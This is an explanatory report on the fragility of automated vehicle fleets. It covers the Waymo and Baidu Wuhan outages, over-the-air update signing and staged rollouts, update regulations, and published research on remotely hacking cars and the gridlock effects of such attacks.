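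This assumes that cars keep sending requests at the same rate while they wait. If each car instead stops until it gets an answer, as Waymo's did, it sends no new requests in the meantime, so the backlog cannot exceed the number of cars. The backlog levels off when the moving cars send requests as fast as the agents can answer them. At ten an hour each, 144 moving cars send 1,440 requests an hour. The other 656 cars are standing still, and each waits about 27 minutes for an answer. The number of stopped cars reaches half that level within about four minutes of the surge, and 90 percent of it within 14 minutes. A manager who waits for complaints before suspending the service will almost certainly act too late.

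Adding staff helps only gradually. With 24 agents, 512 cars would still be stopped, for about 11 minutes each time, and it would take 67 agents to keep up. In March 2026, Waymo had 70 agents for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED. If the cars also block each other and an agent needs a minute to work out which one to move first, 12 agents would leave 728 cars stopped for about an hour each.

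Reducing the number of questions works much better. The original 12 agents could cope if the cars resolved 82 percent of the extra-heavy load themselves, and Waymo's update follows the same logic. These numbers are made up, and a real operator could call in more agents or take cars off the road. But in any fleet that needs human answers, most of the cars will stop if questions come in fast enough.

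### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest robotaxi service in China, and Wuhan was one of its most important cities. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, Wuhan police began to receive reports of Apollo Go cars blocking the road, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. A later article by 凤凰网 gives 80 to 100.

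Some of the cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode, 2026). Other vehicles rear-ended several of them, but nobody was injured. Police and Baidu staff went from car to car, letting passengers out and towing the vehicles away, and finished in the early hours of the next morning.

Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

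The SOS function failed for at least some passengers. One man pressed the button several times and the system hung up each time, 凤凰网 reports. He needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, and rescuers then took a long time to arrive. Another passenger, quoted by FintecDaily, got through in under half a minute. Lu's car moved off the main carriageway after the SOS system responded. An overloaded help service would produce these mixed results, but Baidu has not explained them.

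Baidu has not explained the stop itself either. On 1 April the police gave a preliminary judgement of "system failure", which could describe almost any fault, and said the investigation was continuing. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's servers than suffered a failure of their driving software. By July, 凤凰网 was reporting as fact that the cars had lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. The article gives no source for this.

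Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings. As of late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star. FintecDaily could still find no explanation in September.

Lost contact with the cloud is the most plausible explanation so far. Many cars stopped at about the same time, customer service and the automated message both cited a network problem, and Lu's car could still drive once someone responded. Passengers could phone the police, so the public mobile network had not failed completely, which suggests the problem was in Baidu's own servers. But a faulty command from those servers would have looked much the same to a passenger. Baidu had hundreds of cars in the city, and it is also unclear why some stopped and others apparently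 did not.

This was almost certainly a common-mode failure, in which many cars stop for the same reason, whatever the details. Suppose 1,000 cars each break down once in 1,000 hours, independently. On average one car stops every hour, and the operator can send a tow truck. A hundred independent breakdowns in one evening would be extraordinarily unlikely, so when a hundred cars stop together, they almost always share a cause. Backup parts inside each car do not help against this. A second modem on another network is useless if both modems connect to the same failed server, or if the same power cut has shut down both networks' masts.

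### The permit freeze

In April, officials from three Chinese agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, met representatives of the cities with robotaxis and told them to carry out full safety reviews. The government also stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). This prevented all companies, including Baidu's competitors, from adding robotaxis, beginning new tests or entering new cities, though the competitors kept their existing services running.

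The review finished in late June, and permits returned gradually in July. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Tessier (2026) notes in *Robotaxis en Chine* that this permit covered only tests and did not allow commercial service without a safety driver, and that each city still had to complete its own safety assessment before allowing new trials.

Baidu's return to Wuhan was slower. Residents saw its cars on the road again from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, passengers could reportedly order rides in three districts, mostly on quieter suburban roads, though users in one district waited a long time without getting a car. In late November, the business site 虎嗅网 reported in *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) that city officials were still describing road tests in one district as preparation for a phased return to commercial service.

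The freeze lasted about three months and gave every company a reason to check its fallback plans. But it ended without a public account of what had gone wrong, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews dealt with the cause.

California's regulator could demand written answers from Waymo, so it got a fairly detailed account without a freeze. Some researchers want precautions as well. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, say operators should face extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants a backup for remote operations. Smart Cities Dive reports that Matthew Wansley, who wrote a paper on robotaxi regulation with Smith, wants regulators to run simulated emergencies with the companies. A drill could include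 deliberately cutting a test fleet's connection on a closed road, which might have exposed the Wuhan problem.

### What has to run on board

In San Francisco and probably in Wuhan, cars that could still drive stood in traffic because they were waiting for something from outside. To prevent this, a car has to carry everything it needs to leave the road safely without help. It needs sensing, steering, braking and gap-keeping, a map that reaches at least to the next few exits, and a clock that keeps good time without satellites. It also needs onboard software that chooses what to do in an emergency, and a way for passengers to open the doors and stop the car, since they may have nobody to call.

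Servers can handle jobs that can wait, such as assigning trips, planning routes, balancing traffic between lanes and sending updates. They can also suggest a speed, provided the car has its own safe speed to fall back on. The car should never need regular permission from a server to keep driving, because losing the server would then stop the car. A Chinese national standard that reached its final draft in June 2026 applies the same principle to lost communications.

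A car that loses a service also has to change how it drives. Without radio links it needs a longer gap to meet the stability condition, and without satellite positioning it may have to slow down. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), it would reach an exit 5 km away in just over four minutes. A car that can drive for ten minutes without these services could therefore reach an exit on most motorways, which is much easier than completing a whole trip without them.

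Many current systems stop instead. That is often reasonable on a city street, where traffic is slow and other drivers can go around, but on a fast road a stationary car is a serious hazard. In the earlier example with a 1.5-second headway, cars travel at 30 m/s and each takes up 52 metres of lane. If one car stops and the others cannot leave the lane, the queue behind it grows by almost 5 metres every second. After ten minutes the queue is 2.8 km long and holds 400 cars, and an ambulance or tow truck has to reach the stopped car by another route.

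A partial failure can block the whole road. If one car in ten belongs to the affected fleet and they all stop where they are, each lane has a stopped car about every 520 metres. Working cars from other makers then have to brake or swerve at speed to avoid them. If every car on the road brakes together at the same rate, collisions are less likely, but everyone is stuck.

The shoulder is a better place to stop. In this example, one kilometre of a three-lane road holds about 58 cars. Parked with 7 metres each, they would take up around 400 metres of the shoulder, so in principle they would all fit. But they would have to move over in turn, and emergency vehicles would lose part of their usual route. It is better still for a car to leave at an exit if it can.

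A car that can no longer see or steer must still be able to stop in its lane, but the standard definitions make it too easy to treat this as a normal outcome. Smith has argued for four years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard that excludes simply pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not. In his view, a system that waits for help in this way is arguably Level 3, whatever its maker calls it. By that test, a car would need to show that it can get out of traffic with its connection cut before it could join an automated highway.

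## How do remote updates work, and how do they go wrong without an attacker?

Waymo sent a software fix to its whole fleet remotely after the San Francisco blackout. A manufacturer can repair a million cars this way in a few days, but a faulty update can break them just as quickly. The checks that block an attacker's software do not stop the manufacturer's own mistakes.

### One update, from programmer to car

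Suppose a manufacturer finds that its cars brake slightly late on wet roads and wants to correct the program in the brake ECU.

Programmers change the source code, and a build server turns it into an image, the file of machine instructions that the ECU will run. Cars of the same model may contain different versions of the brake ECU, so one correction can require several images.

Testing usually begins in simulation, moves to a bench where a real ECU is wired to a simulated car, and ends with test cars on a track or road. Engineers check the new behaviour and repeat old tests in case the change broke something that used to work. They cannot test everything. If a car has ten ECUs and each can run any of three software versions, there are 59,049 combinations, before counting differences in hardware, weather and driving.

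The next step is code signing. The manufacturer calculates a hash of the image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a private key. Every car holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file, but it is not evidence that the program works.

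The manufacturer then copies the image to download servers and selects the cars that should get it. Each car downloads the image in the background and checks its signature, hash, ECU type and version number. The car needs enough battery charge to finish the update and usually has to be parked.

Many ECUs have two memory partitions. The car keeps running the old program from one while it writes the new program to the other, so a lost connection or a flat battery does no damage. At the next restart, the ECU switches to the new partition. If the new program doesn't start or fails its self-test, the ECU switches back to the old one (automatic rollback). Some chips check the program's signature again at every start (secure boot).

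Smaller ECUs may not have room for two programs, so they have to erase the old one before installing the new one. An interruption can then leave them useless until a mechanic replaces the software. Rollback also catches only the failures that a self-test can detect. If the new brake program starts normally but brakes even later than the old one, the installation will still count as a success.

Even an update without bugs can cause trouble if a car installs it at the wrong time. In January 2019, someone test-driving a NIO electric car in Beijing accepted an update on its screen while stopped in traffic on Chang'an Avenue. The car could not move for more than an hour.

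### Dividing up the keys

If a single key signs every update, anyone who steals it can install any program on any car. Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, divides signing authority so that an attacker has to break into at least two parts of the system.

The manufacturer runs two repositories. The Image repository holds every program the manufacturer has released and signed information about each one. The Director repository looks up which ECUs and software versions a particular car has, and signs a list of what that car should install. The car's main updating computer, called the Primary, accepts a program only if the Director's list matches the Image repository's signed information about it.

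The Director has to sign a fresh list whenever a car requests one, so its keys are on a server connected to the internet. The Image repository changes only when there is new software, so the manufacturer can keep its most valuable keys offline, for example in a safe.

Each repository has four signing roles. The Targets role signs the hash and size of each image. The Snapshot role signs a record of which information the repository released together. The Timestamp role signs a short, frequently renewed statement of whether there is anything new. The Root role signs the list of keys that the other roles use, so the manufacturer can replace a stolen key. On the Image repository, the Targets role can delegate some of its signing, so that a brake supplier signs only brake software.

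Snapshot and Timestamp exist because an attacker can do harm with genuine software. In a rollback attack, the car installs an old version with a known security hole. In a freeze attack, the car keeps receiving an old but properly signed response, so it never detects that a repair is available. A mix-and-match attack combines genuine programs that do not work together. Cars counter these attacks by rejecting version numbers lower than the ones they have, signed information that has expired, and files that don't match the Snapshot record. Checking for expiry depends on having the correct time, so Uptane requires a secure way for ECUs to get it.

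The damage from a stolen key depends on the role:

| Stolen key | What the thief could do | What still limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new releases from cars whose connection the thief controls | The thief cannot add or alter software |
| Snapshot | Very little alone; with the Timestamp key, present mismatched release information | The programs themselves are still genuine |
| A brake supplier's key | Sign a malicious brake program | Both repositories still have to offer it to cars |
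| All the Director's online keys | Tell cars to install genuine programs that do not work together | The Image repository does not list the thief's own programs |
| The Image repository's Targets key | Approve a malicious program for any ECU | The Director still has to tell cars to install it |
| Root, for one repository | Replace that repository's other keys and take it over | The other repository still has to agree |

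An attacker who controls both repositories can install anything. A car's small ECUs are more vulnerable because Uptane lets them do a partial check, which can rely on the Director's signature alone and leave the other checks to the Primary. An attacker with the Director's keys and control of a car's Primary could therefore install malicious software on those ECUs.

Uptane does not protect against a break-in at the build server or malicious code in a program the manufacturer has signed. Similarly, if the manufacturer signs a faulty program by mistake, the signatures are still genuine, and the system delivers the program intact to every car on the list.

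### Two faulty releases

Over a weekend in October 2025, Jeep sent an update to its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Press reports described it as an update to Uconnect, the system behind the car's screen and mobile connection. Owners reported that their cars had lost drive power, some on a highway. The cars had apparently installed the update and restarted normally, then failed later on the road, when an automatic rollback could no longer help. Jeep's parent company, Stellantis, withdrew the update and sent a correction within days.

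A similar problem occurred in October 2021 with version 10.3 of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" beta, a driver-assistance system that volunteers were testing on public roads. Some cars gave false collision warnings or braked unnecessarily. Tesla found that two chips in the driving computer could fail to communicate properly when the car woke from a low-power mode, which caused the software to misjudge the speed of nearby vehicles. A tester who fully restarted the car before each drive would probably never have seen the fault.

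Tesla had already held the release back briefly because its own testers had found a problem with left turns. It began returning cars to the previous version within about a day of the release, and soon sent out a corrected version. The recall covered nearly 12,000 cars. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the public test by saying that internal testing cannot cover every hardware configuration in all conditions. That is true, but it is a better reason to start with a few hundred cars than with thousands.

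Tesla's quick reversal also shows a conflict between two safeguards. A car that rejects all older software is protected against rollback attacks, but it also rejects the older version needed to fix a bad release. The manufacturer can avoid this by giving the old program a new, higher version number and signing it again. It needs to prepare for this in advance, or it may discover during an emergency that the cars won't accept the fix.

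In both cases, a person was in the driving seat. A Tesla driver could press the accelerator to cancel the braking, and a Jeep driver could try to coast to the shoulder. On an automated highway, the software would have to handle the fault itself, possibly while the surrounding cars had the same fault.

### Waymo's work-zone recalls

Waymo used an update to fix a different problem in June 2026, after 13 of its robotaxis had driven into closed freeway work zones. The company gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator.

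In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the work zone, or both. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again. The cars kept operating on ordinary streets, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway* (2026).

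Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. In the United States, a recall is a formal commitment to remedy a safety defect, and it doesn't necessarily take the vehicles off the road. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. The new software was better at recognising work zones, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff do more if a car entered a work zone.

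Waymo took a day to restrict where its cars could drive. The software repair took four weeks to begin and six to complete, even though the company owned every car and did not have to wait for customers to accept the update.

The repair was also incomplete. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a later filing that lists at least eight more entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. These involved Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, but the June recall had covered only the fifth. Wilkins writes that Waymo changed the software again on 6 November and that three cars entered a coned-off lane a few days later. But the Associated Press (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November. If these are the same three cars,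 one of the dates is wrong, and it is unclear whether the November change failed.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November because its cars kept entering work zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo, which had been driving on freeways in five of its 13 areas, then stopped using them everywhere (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it issued a new recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall, and said that none of the work-zone entries had caused a collision or injury (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed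 Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

These counts show that a defect can remain after every car has received the remedy. They are not enough to determine whether the June update made entries rarer, because they leave out how many work zones the cars handled correctly.

It is also unclear whether Waymo's school-bus recall fixed the fault. Some cars had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo finished updating the fleet in November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry into the remedy a year later because most of the known incidents had happened after the update.

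Another defect meant that Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but fail to stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo temporarily limited where and when the cars could drive while engineers developed a permanent fix. This is often the safest quick response, but it depends on having somewhere else to drive, such as the city streets Waymo's cars could return to. Excluding automated vehicles from a fully automated highway would close it.

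### Releasing to a few cars first

A manufacturer can limit the harm from a bad update by sending it to a small group of cars, watching them, and then widening the release. How well this works depends on how rare the fault is.

Suppose a million cars each drive 40 km a day, and a new update has a fault that appears once per 100,000 km on average. If every car gets the update at once, they drive 40 million km a day with it and the fault appears about 400 times. If 1 percent of the cars get it, they drive 400,000 km a day and the fault appears about four times.

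A stage of 0.1 percent is safer still, but a faulty update may produce no events on the first day. The 1,000 cars in this stage drive 40,000 km a day and average 0.4 events. If the events are independent, the chance of seeing none on the first day is e^(−0.4), or about 67 percent. A manufacturer that saw none and then released the update to everyone would probably have about 400 events the next day. Over a week, the 0.1 percent stage would average 2.8 events, and the chance of seeing none would fall to about 6 percent. With a 1 percent stage, that chance is below 2 percent on the first day.

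The manufacturer also has to recognise the events as a new fault. Suppose the fault is unnecessary braking, and the old software already did this once per 100,000 km. The cars in the 1 percent stage would then have about eight events a day instead of the normal four. Even without a new fault, they would have eight or more on about one day in 20, so a single day's count is weak evidence. Comparing the updated cars with similar cars on the old software over several days would give stronger evidence.

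Rarer faults may go undetected in any reasonable trial. If a fault appears once per ten million km, it would appear on average once every 25 days in the 1 percent stage, but four times a day in the full fleet. The manufacturer therefore has to keep monitoring for faults after the full release and be able to reverse the update.

The first cars to receive an update also need to resemble the rest of the fleet. Testing it on a thousand cars in California will not reveal a fault that occurs only in icy conditions, and testing it on cars driven every day might not reveal one that occurs after a car has been parked for a long time.

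On an automated highway, some faults also appear only when updated cars follow each other. In the earlier example of a shorter headway, each car amplified a disturbance by only 1.6 percent, and the effect became obvious after 50 or more cars. If 1 percent of cars have the new setting and are scattered at random, the chance that three particular cars in a row all have it is one in a million. The operator would therefore need to test long lines of updated cars, either on a test track or in a lane with wide gaps and a low speed limit. It would also need to test old and new versions together, since every gradual release produces mixed traffic.

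### UN Regulation 156 and China's standard

The main international rule on vehicle updates is *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) from UNECE, the UN body that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules. It took effect in January 2021. The European Union has applied it to new models since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use the UN approval system, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

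Approval has two parts, according to *UNECE R156* by the software company itemis. An authority first audits the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates throughout a vehicle's life. The authority then assesses the vehicle type.

Before each release, the manufacturer has to identify which vehicles will get the update, check that it is compatible with their other software, and assess whether it affects safety or anything the authority approved. If the update changes an approved function, such as steering, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority before releasing it. Manufacturers give the approved software an identification number called an RXSWIN, which an inspector can read from the car and compare with the approval. In an example from the testing company UL, the number for steering software starts with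 "RX79", because steering falls under UN Regulation 79, and ends with the manufacturer's own version number.

The vehicle must reject altered or unauthorised updates and start an installation only if it has enough power to finish. If the installation fails, the vehicle must restore the previous version or reach a safe state. The manufacturer must tell the user what the update is for and which functions will be unavailable during installation. If driving during installation would be unsafe, the vehicle must prevent the user from driving.

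China's equivalent is a mandatory national standard, GB 44496-2024, which has applied to new models since January 2026 and in 2028 will extend to models already on sale. It also combines an audit of the manufacturer's procedures with requirements for the vehicle, including notice to the user, checks before installation and safe handling of failures. People inside must still be able to unlock the doors during an update.

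Both rules should make careless releases less common and make it easier to find out afterwards which cars had which software. But a manufacturer could follow every procedure and still release a bad update. For example, it could overlook a link between the infotainment system and the motor, and record in good faith that the update does not affect safety. Neither rule sets a minimum size or duration for a staged release, or a deadline for withdrawing a bad update.

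### How fast should an update go out?

Each day of a staged rollout leaves most cars running the old software. If that software is dangerous, the delay prolongs the risk, and a simple calculation shows when the delay is justified.

Suppose the old software causes R harmful events a day across the fleet, and the update would stop them. The update has a probability p of containing a new fault that would cause H events a day across the fleet. The manufacturer would notice this fault within a day. Releasing the update to every car at once risks p·H events on average. Trying it on a few cars for a day first means accepting nearly all of the R events from the old fault. The trial is worthwhile if p·H is greater than R.

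If one update in 50 has a serious fault (p = 0.02), a day's delay is justified only if the new fault would be more than 50 times as harmful as the old one. With R at 400 events a day, H must exceed 20,000. For an urgent repair on ordinary roads, this favours releasing the update quickly once the normal tests are complete. But most updates add functions or fix minor faults, so R is close to zero and there is little reason to hurry. On an automated highway, H could also be very large, because a fault that stops cars in their lanes affects everyone behind them.

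Security repairs are harder to judge. Uptane's list of threats includes an attacker who compares the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw the update fixes. Attackers can therefore use the first stage of a release to learn how to break into cars still waiting for the update, so R may rise with every day of the trial.

A temporary restriction can make the choice easier. Lowering the speed limit or lengthening the gaps between cars reduces the harm from the old fault while engineers test the new software on a few cars. The restriction is also a remote change to every car, so the operator should test it long before it is needed.

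## How can an outsider gain control of many vehicles?

An outsider who stole a manufacturer's signing keys could send malicious updates to its whole fleet, but researchers have taken control of cars without stealing keys. They got in through the car's radios, the manufacturer's servers or its suppliers, or they fooled the car with false signals from the road. The method largely determines how much an attacker can do and to how many cars.

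| Route | What the attacker gets | How many cars |
|---|---|---|
| The car's radios | The computer behind the radio, and sometimes the brakes or steering | Nearby cars over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi; possibly every car with the same flaw over the mobile network |
| The manufacturer's servers and dealer websites | Any command the servers can send, usually for locks, location and remote starting | Potentially the whole fleet |
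| The supply chain | Whatever the supplier's part or software can do | Every car that contains it, sometimes across several makes |
| False messages and sensor signals | Influence over how the car reacts, but no control of its computers | Usually the cars near the transmitter |

### Two university studies

In 2010, researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego plugged a laptop into an ordinary car's internal network. They could control the engine and apply or release individual brakes, whatever the driver did. Critics pointed out that this attack required getting inside the car, and that anyone who could do that could also cut its brake lines.

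Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, from the same group, answered them a year later in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. They looked for ways into a mass-produced sedan from outside and took it over through a mechanic's diagnostic equipment, a music file on a CD, the Bluetooth link for hands-free calls and the car's built-in mobile phone. An attacker could use the phone from any distance, because its software did not properly check who was calling. Even the CD player gave access to the brakes, because it shared an internal network with the ECUs that run the car.

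The group found that an attacker who infects a dealership's laptop can also infect every car that comes in for service, because the laptop connects to each one. The group also took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and made both respond to a single command sent over the internet. For safety, the command only made their audio systems chime.

Checkoway and colleagues knew of no real attacks and called mass sabotage highly speculative. They thought theft and eavesdropping were more likely, and they demonstrated both.

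### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway from miles away. The driver, *Wired* reporter Andy Greenberg, had volunteered for the test, according to Fortune (2015). Miller and Valasek cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls*.

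Valasek and Miller broke into a Jeep through its Uconnect screen system. According to Autoblog (2015), a security hole in the system's mobile connection let them reach the car without touching it. Uconnect was also linked to the car's internal network, so their access extended beyond the screen. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), they emphasised that they had not modified the Jeep beforehand, which removed the critics' main objection.

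ITS International reports that the flaw seemed to affect every Chrysler vehicle with Uconnect from late 2013 to early 2015, although the two researchers had tested their full set of attacks only on the Jeep. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners had to install the repair from a USB stick or visit a dealer, which takes months across a fleet that size. Within days, the mobile operator Sprint blocked the attack route in its own network, which protected cars whose owners had not installed the repair.

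A year later, this time with a laptop plugged into the car, the pair made the same Jeep turn sharply at speed by sending false messages that overrode the correct ones on its internal network (Fowler, 2016). Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) adds that the Jeep lacked the security repair and that the attack would be extremely difficult in practice. Still, the attack showed that someone who reaches the internal network may be able to get around the limits built into individual ECUs.

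In 2025, the security company PCAutomotive entered a 2020 Nissan Leaf through Bluetooth, kept its access over the mobile network and remotely turned the steering wheel while the car was moving. Vehicles and their chargers also have many possible entry points. At Pwn2Own Automotive, a hacking contest held in Tokyo in January 2026, competitors demonstrated 76 previously unknown flaws, mostly in chargers and infotainment systems. Most of these would give an attacker initial access, but reaching the brakes or steering would take further work.

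### From the car to the server

Breaking into a car's modem takes months of work on that model. The manufacturer's servers already have permission to send commands to the cars, so a flaw in those servers can be easier to exploit and affect far more vehicles.

In June 2024, Sam Curry and other researchers found that they could send commands to a Kia using only its licence plate number. The flaw was in Kia's website for dealers, which gave outsiders a dealer's authority, according to TechRadar's *Millions of Kia cars could have been hacked*. Curry's *Hacking Kia* lists the exposed functions by model. An attacker could locate the car, lock or unlock it, start or stop it remotely, sound the horn, flash the lights and, on some models, access the cameras. The attacker could also obtain the owner's name, phone number and addresses, and become a second user of the car without the owner's knowledge.

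Nearly all the cars on the list from 2022 or later exposed every function except, in many cases, the cameras. Many from 2018 and 2019 exposed only their location or nothing. The Drive's *Hackers Found Millions of Kias Could Be Tracked* reports that the flaw gave no access to the brakes, steering or immobiliser. Kia fixed the flaw and found no sign that criminals had used it.

In November 2024, Curry and Shubham Shah found a similar weakness at Subaru, in a website for employees that failed to check properly who was logging in. Curry, in *Hacking Subaru*, published in January 2025, reports that it gave access to all customer accounts and connected vehicles in the United States, Canada and Japan. An attacker could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate a car, see where it had been over the past year to within 5 metres, and read the owner's personal data. Neither steering nor braking is on the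 list. (On services like these, "stop" normally ends a remote start and does not halt a car in traffic.)

The researchers unlocked a friend's car with her permission, and she received no notification. Subaru fixed the vulnerability within 24 hours. *Hackers Were Able to Remotely Hijack and Track Certain Subaru Models* (Smith, 2025) quotes the company as saying that nobody had compromised any customer accounts.

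Subaru also has a stronger remote command. Its *Repair Process for Vehicles* (2022) describes an immobiliser that the company's call centre can help activate when an owner has a police report of a theft. Curry does not list the immobiliser among the exposed functions, but it is an example of what a manufacturer's servers can control.

The Kia attack took about 30 seconds per car. At that rate, commanding a million cars one after another would take almost a year, while a program that handled a thousand at once would need about eight hours. The number of commands the server accepts from one account can therefore determine whether a flaw like this becomes a fleet-wide attack.

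An attacker who breaks into a carmaker's servers can reach driving functions if those servers can change the car's software. In late 2025, the security company Kaspersky described an audit of an unnamed carmaker. The auditors got in through a flaw in a contractor's public website, reached the systems that manage the cars' modems and loaded altered software onto a modem, which gave them access to the engine and transmission. Kaspersky concluded that an attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while a car was moving. Kia's and Subaru's drivers were safer because those particular websites could send only limited commands, but a manufacturer's other servers may be able to control much more.

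### Suppliers and false signals

Carmakers buy much of their software from other companies or take it from open-source projects, and they do not always know who wrote it. Consumer Watchdog's *Kill Switch*, a 2019 campaign report based on interviews with anonymous industry engineers, gives the example of FreeRTOS, a small operating system. In 2018, researchers found serious flaws in it. According to the report, Tesla used FreeRTOS in important systems but never said whether it had fixed the flaws.

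One supplier's mistake can affect several makes. In 2025, PCAutomotive found flaws in Bluetooth software used by Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Škoda. An attacker had to be near a car to exploit them, so only a small fraction of the vulnerable cars could be attacked at once. Malicious code planted at the supplier would be worse, because the carmaker might sign it and send it to the whole fleet.

Owners and insurers add more equipment later, such as the small tracking devices that plug into a car's diagnostic port, which Foster and Koscher (2015) discuss in *Exploring Controller Area Networks*. Foster had found that some of their makers had barely considered security. In 2015, his group applied and disabled the brakes of a slow-moving Corvette by sending text messages to one of these devices.

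An attacker can also give a car's computers false information without altering them. Checkoway and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers sent false tyre-pressure readings by radio and accidentally disabled the ECU that received them. The short-range radio links they consider work over 5 to 300 metres, so an attacker has to be near each target. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis without using a radio, by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

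On an ordinary street, these attacks affect a few cars, but on an automated highway every car behind the target may have to brake too. Signed radio messages help only partly, because a car with a valid certificate can still sign a report of an obstacle that does not exist.

### How many hacked cars would block Manhattan?

An attacker who can only stop cars could still do a lot of damage. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many cars would have to stop at once to split Manhattan's road network into disconnected parts.

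Researchers first simulated a three-lane road on which each car followed the one ahead and changed lanes when that helped. They then froze randomly chosen cars, as if they had been hacked. The share of hacked cars ranged from none to all across the runs, and traffic stopped completely in about 85 percent of them. Whether it stopped depended on the number of hacked cars per kilometre, and the number of working cars made little difference. The road was blocked once there was a hacked car in every lane and these cars were too close together for others to pass between them.

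The probability that this happens somewhere on a road is:

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(n−1) · (2 − s/L)^(n−1)]^((L·d)^n)

Here n is the number of lanes, L is the length of the road, and d is the number of hacked cars per kilometre in each lane. The distance s is 14 metres, twice the length of road that a car occupies in dense traffic. If two hacked cars in neighbouring lanes are closer together than that, another car cannot pass between them. The expression in square brackets is the chance that a given group of hacked cars, one from each lane, leaves a way through. The exponent is the number of possible groups.

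For example, if a two-lane road 1 km long has six hacked cars in each lane, any pair with one car in each lane has a 2.8 percent chance of blocking the road. There are 36 such pairs, so the chance of a blockage is 64 percent.

Vivek and colleagues applied the formula to every street on a map of Manhattan. At about 13 hacked cars per kilometre in each lane, the network broke into separate areas, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. That density is about 10 percent of the cars the streets can hold, or 30 percent of the cars in moderate traffic. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about 10 percent of the vehicles registered in New York State. If an attacker stopped all of one maker's cars at rush hour, the chance of breaking up the network would be over 40 percent, and with two makers' cars it would be over 95 percent.

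These shares assume that every car of a make has the same flaw, including old ones with no modem. The model also assumes that cars stop in random positions, although many drivers could coast to the kerb, and it leaves out junctions and people who might push or tow cars away. The formula fitted recordings of real traffic well, but there is no mass hack to compare it with. The model is best read as an estimate of the first minutes after an attack. When about 100 robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan, crews had cleared them by the early morning. Even 2,500 hacked cars would leave over 95 percent of Manhattan's streets connected, although in one run they blocked most of the roads in a neighbourhood south of Central Park.

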